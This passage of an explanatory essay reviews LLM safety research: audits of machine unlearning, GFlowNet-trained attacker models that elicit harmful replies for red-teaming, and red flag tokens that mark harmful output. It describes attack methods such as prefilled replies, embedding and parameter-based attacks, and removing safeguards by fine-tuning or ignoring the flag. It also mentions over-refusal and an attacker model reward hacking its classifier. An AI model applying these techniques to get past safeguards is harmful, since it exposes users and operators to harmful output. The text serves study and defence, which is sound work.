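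TOFU is a benchmark of invented facts, so a model can't have learned them elsewhere. Schwinn and colleagues trained Llama 2 on TOFU, then used two standard methods to make it forget 1% of the material. They scored the answers by ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. Ordinary prompting gave 0.28 and 0.26 for the two methods, and the audit raised both to between 0.49 and 0.54. An answer can share words with the reference and still get the fact wrong, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean the model recalled half the facts. The paper also describes its cumulative ROUGE score as the minimum over several answers, although a worst-case test would use the maximum, so it isn't clear what the numbers measure.

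Schwinn and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not check whether pushing a model towards agreeable answers leads it to make things up more often. Attack studies commonly count any coherent reply as a success without checking that it is correct. The Harry Potter test partly avoids this problem because it checks for the right name, but it accepts that name even when the surrounding text is nonsense. For example, when asked about the three-headed dog, the model under attack produced a string of emojis before "Fluffy".

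Better unlearning may be possible. Reisizadeh and colleagues built a method that repeatedly samples from the model during unlearning and adds the worst leaks to the material it must forget. On TOFU, the resulting model leaked almost nothing over 128 samples. The result on a set of news articles was more modest, with the method beating earlier ones for most values of *k*. Both tests used ordinary sampling, so they don't show what someone with full access could recover. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues more generally that passing a benchmark is not evidence that information is inaccessible, and recommends looking for it in other ways, such as through other languages and adversarial questioning.

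### Publishing attacks and the limits of technical fixes

Attackers can learn the same things from these papers as defenders. In their 2023 ethics statement, Schwinn and three colleagues said that raising awareness was the best approach because technical means seemed unlikely to solve the problem completely. People who know a model's limits are less likely to use it where failure would be dangerous. The group had run no experiments on publicly deployed chatbots. *Soft Prompt Threats*, published a year later, takes the same view and recommends embedding attacks for examining models before release. It also questions whether current methods can protect open-weight models from misuse at all.

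In the October 2026 paper, Dobre and five colleagues argue more specifically that developers are building systems that keep internal state to save money, and that designers should know the risk before such systems spread. They judge that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the dangers and plan to release their code without restrictions. Their attack needs full access to a model, which limits its direct use against closed models. However, they did not test whether it transfers to those models, and they warn readers not to treat the access requirement as a guarantee of safety. They experimented only on open-weight models in their own environment.

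The argument for disclosure is easier to accept for the 2026 paper than for the 2024 one, because the later paper includes a remedy. Recomputing the retained state takes time and memory and can make the model less accurate, but a company can do it on its own servers. Developers can't repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

The group had doubts about a complete technical solution but did not dismiss partial ones. In the 2023 paper, they noted early signs that filters might work better for language than they had for images, and in the 2025 position paper they cited strong results from classifiers that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. A language filter can check a request or reply for harmful meaning, whereas an image defence had to detect changes too small to see.

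## Two ways to train safer language models

Dobre co-wrote two proposals for improving safety training. One trains a model to refuse harmful requests using a wider range of examples. The other teaches a model to mark its harmful replies, while leaving the replies mostly unchanged.

### Why one good attack is not enough

Suppose the detective-novel publisher trains its chatbot on a thousand rewordings of "Who is the murderer?", each followed by a refusal. The chatbot may still answer a reader who asks which character goes to prison in the last chapter, because none of the examples resembled that question. Safety training has the same weakness, so it needs many kinds of request. It also needs requests the model currently gets wrong, since a model learns little from refusing what it already refuses.

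People can write such requests by hand, but slowly, so researchers train a second language model, the attacker, to write them. The target model replies to each request, a classifier scores how harmful the reply is, and the attacker receives the score as a reward. The usual training methods push the attacker towards the highest average reward, which works against variety. Take three kinds of request, A, B and C, with rewards of 5, 3 and 2. An attacker that always produces A earns 5 on average. One that produces A half the time, B 30% of the time and C 20% of the time earns

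0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.8.

Any departure from A lowers the average, so the attacker ends up producing only A, and the safety training that follows covers only A.

A GFlowNet has a different goal. It learns to produce each object *x* with a probability *P*(*x*) proportional to its reward *R*(*x*), so the mix of 50%, 30% and 20% is exactly what it aims for. One common way to train it uses the penalty

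(ln [*Z* · *P*(*x*) / *R*(*x*)])²,

where *Z* is a learned estimate of the total reward, here 10. With the right shares the penalty is zero everywhere: for A, 10 × 0.5 / 5 = 1, and ln 1 = 0. If the attacker drifts to producing A 90% of the time and C only 5%, the penalty is about 0.35 on A and 1.92 on C. A GFlowNet can also learn from requests that earlier versions of the attacker wrote, so C still enters the training after the attacker has almost stopped producing it.

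Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, applied this to safety testing. Their reward combined how harmful the target's reply was with how natural the request sounded, because a simple filter can catch gibberish. The GFlowNet alone did well against models with little or no safety training. It succeeded far less often against better-protected models, probably because so few requests worked that the attacker had little to learn from. The results also depended heavily on how the team weighted the parts of the reward.

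They therefore added a smoothing phase, in which they trained a fresh copy of the attacker to imitate the successful requests from the first phase, giving each request equal weight. Small differences in reward then no longer mattered, so the attacker learned from the whole collection rather than only the few requests that scored highest. The smoothing phase took under 5% of the total training time.

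In a comparison on Gemma 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, the standard reward-maximising method REINFORCE collapsed. Its requests drew a harmful reply 98.45% of the time, but nearly all of them were the same, and they failed completely on nine of the ten other models the team tried. The GFlowNet with smoothing succeeded 85.16% of the time on Gemma 2B and between 23% and 77% of the time on the other ten. PPO with a novelty bonus, which rewards the attacker for avoiding repetition, found no requests that worked on Gemma 2B.

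### Tuning a model on the requests

The safety-tuning experiment used the same Gemma model. Lee and colleagues generated 1,024 requests with each of six methods: REINFORCE, PPO, the two GFlowNet variants, an attacker that imitated existing collections of harmful requests, and an attacker given a few examples from those collections in its prompt. They had Gemma write refusals to the requests, trained six copies of the model, one on each set, and then sent every copy the requests from all six methods. Llama Guard, a language model from Meta trained to recognise harmful text, scored the replies.

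| Requests used for tuning | Harmful replies to REINFORCE requests | To GFlowNet requests | To GFlowNet requests after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 98.45% | 11.57% | 85.16% |
| Imitation of existing requests | 0% | 11.93% | 92.27% |
| A few examples in the prompt | 0% | 10.82% | 82.50% |
| REINFORCE | 0% | 11.09% | 81.09% |
| PPO with novelty bonus | 0% | 11.57% | 85.16% |
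| GFlowNet | 0% | 11.13% | 88.07% |
| GFlowNet with smoothing | 0% | 0.74% | 3.75% |

Lee and colleagues conclude, correctly, that tuning on their requests makes a model robust to other attackers trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). But the comparison with REINFORCE and PPO is a weak test, because every tuned copy resisted the REINFORCE requests completely and the PPO requests had not worked even on the original model. The copy tuned on PPO requests is also puzzling, because it resists REINFORCE even though its rates in the last two columns exactly match the original model's, as if the tuning had changed nothing.

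The requests written by the attacker that saw a few examples provide better evidence. The copy tuned on smoothed GFlowNet requests gave harmful replies to 1.68% of them, compared with 15% to 19% for four of the other five copies. The drop from 85.16% to 3.75% is much larger, but the same attacker wrote the training requests, so it partly measures whether the model learned its training material. Even the requests behind the 1.68% figure were not wholly unfamiliar, because all six attackers had learned from the same two public collections of harmful requests.

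The table also suggests that the requests used for tuning need to be effective as well as varied, since only the set with both qualities made a large difference. Tuning on the imitation method's requests, which were varied but rarely worked, left the model as exposed to the smoothed GFlowNet as before. Tuning on REINFORCE's requests, which nearly always worked but had almost no variety, did little better.

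Attackers in this experiment could not adapt to the tuned model, which is a serious gap given how well Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks later worked. The GFlowNet method would suit a stricter test because a developer could treat each newly tuned model as a new target. Lee and colleagues showed that they could re-score the requests stored from one target against another and repeat only the smoothing phase, which takes little compute.

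### Ordinary ability and the choice of classifier

Six standard benchmarks showed almost no loss of general ability. The average score went from 39.12% to 39.11%, and the largest fall was from 40.36% to 39.25% on ARC, a set of science questions. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics exercises, could hardly have shown a loss, because the original model solved only 0.83% of its problems. None of the benchmarks measures over-refusal, the most likely side effect of training on refusals. A model that has learned to react to risky-sounding words may refuse a harmless question, such as where to shoot a good photograph.

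The method depends on the classifier that supplies the reward. When the team replaced Llama Guard with a hate-speech classifier, the attacker learned to write offensive requests that Llama 2 refused. In the team's examples, the hate-speech classifier scored these exchanges between 0.72 and 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Llama Guard scored them at 0.02 or less. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

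Llama Guard also makes mistakes. It gave a score of 0.92 to a reply from Gemma that only describes, in general terms, how layers of powder make up a pill. Its scores were used both to reward the attacker and to mark the final test, so its errors could affect the training requests and the results in the same direction. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier limits the method and that harm depends on social context. *A Coin Flip for Safety* supports their caution with its finding that such judges do badly on attacked models. Having people mark a sample of replies would have helped show how many of the 85.16% were actually harmful.

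### A symbol in place of a refusal

Lee's team kept the usual aim of safety training, which is to replace harmful answers with refusals. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) object to that aim in *A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Detection with Red Flag Tokens*. A refusal is completely different from the answer the model would otherwise have given, so training has to change the model's behaviour drastically, which they argue damages its abilities. Training the model to refuse may also leave a weak point at the start of the reply, because a language model generates each token based on those before it. If an attack makes the reply open with agreement, the model tends to continue in the same way.

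Their alternative is the red flag token. The publisher's chatbot might start to reveal the ending, emit the flag, and continue. The website's software can detect the flag and withhold the reply, so the reader never sees it.

The model learns to use the flag from harmful replies in which the flag has been inserted and from harmless conversations without it. Training minimises a weighted sum of three quantities:

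loss = 3 · *C*_flag + 1 · *D*_after + 8 · *D*_harmless.

*C*_flag is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the flag at a suitable point in a harmful reply. *C*_flag falls from about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01 to about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9, so this term trains the model to output the flag.

*D*_after compares the new model's predictions for the text after the flag with the original model's predictions for the same reply without a flag. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they separate. If the original model gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the new one gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is about 0.02. Keeping this term low lets the new model flag a reply without altering the rest of it.

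*D*_harmless is the same comparison on harmless conversations. Because the original model never outputs the flag, this term also discourages false alarms. The team trained three open-weight models, Llama 3.2 3B, a Mistral model and Phi-3.5, and gave this term the largest weight, 8, for all three.

Other researchers had already used special tokens for safety. *A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Mitigation with Red Flag Tokens* (2025), a later version of the work, compares several of these methods. One from 2024 puts a "refuse" or "respond" token at the start of a reply, before the model has written anything it could assess. Another puts a harmfulness tag at the end, when a reader watching the text appear has already seen the reply. A third emits a reset token and then refuses. The red flag token can appear at any point, and the basic method doesn't force a refusal afterwards.

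### Detection and false alarms

Xhonneux and colleagues compared the red flag with the untrained models, with the refuse-or-respond token, and with continuous adversarial training (CAT), which trains a model to resist attacks on its embeddings. They report detection and false-alarm rates in graphs, without exact figures. The flag detected harmful replies much better than the refuse-or-respond token. It also worked well when an attack supplied the opening of the reply and when a second language model kept rewording the request. In long conversations that turned from ordinary topics to a harmful request, the flag's probability stayed low during the harmless replies and rose sharply at the harmful one, although the training conversations had only one exchange.

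Attacks that use the model's parameters to search for a damaging string of text were more successful. The trained models resisted them considerably better than the originals did, but still not well. Xhonneux and colleagues take this as a sign that such attacks break the link between harmful text and the flag. Adding CAT improved robustness further, so the two methods seem to cover different weaknesses. The team trained everything on a single graphics processor and expects better results from more careful tuning.

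*Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) points out that most requests to a chatbot are benign, so even a small false-positive rate produces many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of a million replies are harmful, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It raises 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in twelve is correct. If the software blocks every flagged reply, the red flag can cause a form of over-refusal too.

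A flag is easier to count than a refusal because software can find a symbol without interpreting prose. Xhonneux and colleagues present this as an advantage for evaluation, but evaluators must still determine whether an unflagged reply was harmful. In their tests, they used GPT-4o to judge this based on the beginning of each reply.

### Whether the flag disturbs the model less

Training with the flag should change the model's predictions less than refusal training does. Two of the three terms in its loss are meant to hold those predictions in place, while refusal training deliberately moves them. But the experiments don't settle whether this works better in practice. CAT is much more demanding than ordinary refusal training, so a comparison with CAT doesn't show how much ordinary refusal training affects the model. The base models had also had safety training before the flag was added, so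 the experiments measure the effect of adding the flag to refusals, rather than replacing refusals with it.

Lee and colleagues' experiment is evidence against the strong form of the objection. They trained a model on refusals alone, and its average score across six benchmarks barely moved. The objection also became milder between the two red flag papers. According to the first abstract, refusal-based methods "inherently compromise model capabilities". According to the later one, the changes these methods make are "often brittle" and degrade performance on desirable tasks, which is easier to defend.

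One test directly checked useful ability after fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new data). Some companies let customers fine-tune their models, which can remove the safety training, on purpose or by accident. Xhonneux and colleagues store their own training in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that the company can add back afterwards. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, raising its score from 24.1% to 61.0%. The score was 62.2% with one safety adapter added and 59.4% with the red flag adapter applied twice, so restoring the safeguard had little effect on this task. When the customer was an attacker, there was still some trade-off between safety and usefulness, but it was better than without the flag.

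### Who controls the signal

A company that runs the model on its own servers also runs the software that reads the flag, and visitors to its website cannot switch that software off. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can ignore the flag, stop the model from producing it, or train it away. Ignoring the flag takes no skill and leaves the harmful reply intact, because training on *D*_after teaches the model to continue as if it had not produced the flag. A refusal is at least an obstacle for the downloader, although *Soft Prompt Threats* found that refusals do not withstand full access to the model either.

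Xhonneux and colleagues designed the method for models that people use through a web page or a programming interface. They warn that anyone with enough access can bypass it and that it should not be the only safeguard on a very capable model. They also worry that developers might rely on the flag instead of removing harmful abilities during training.

Their other concern is censorship, since an operator could train the same flag on any subject it wanted to suppress. The newsletter arxiviq, in *Position*, describes a paper by Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann that won an award at ICML 2026 for examining this concern across the field. Ball and Hackemann link alignment techniques, from choosing training data to filtering a model's output, to their possible use by state censors. The red flag carries this risk because *C*_flag rewards the model for marking whatever its trainers have labelled, whether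 or not it is harmful.

### From marking harm to correcting it

The earlier red flag paper was mainly about detection, and the later version adds a way for the model to act on its own warning. Xhonneux and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt in which the model stops to reason after emitting the flag. The model can then steer away from the harmful reply, or continue if it concludes that the alarm was false. This needs no further training because it relies on the model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt, an ability Xhonneux and Dobre had earlier used to undo refusals. Xhonneux and colleagues also report that the flag works in languages the model does not officially support, such as Japanese for Llama 3.

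Correction gives up part of the original idea because the reply changes after the flag. It also takes extra computation, but only when the flag appears. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025) describes a related method in which the model repeatedly reviews its own answer while writing it. More rounds of review made the answers safer but slower to produce, so the method includes a small predictor that estimates how many rounds each request needs. The model's own red flag could do a similar job by starting a review only where the model has detected a problem. By 2026, other researchers were training reasoning models to emit a self-reflection token and recover from harmful text. This training builds into the model's parameters the behavior that the red flag version gets from examples in the prompt.

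Lee's and Xhonneux's methods could also work together. Lee and colleagues changed the requests used in training and kept refusal as the desired output, while Xhonneux and colleagues changed the output. The latter group acknowledges that how well the flag tracks harm depends on the training data, and the harmful replies a GFlowNet attacker draws out would add more varied examples. But those examples would depend on the attacker's classifier, so a model could learn to flag descriptions of how pills are made.
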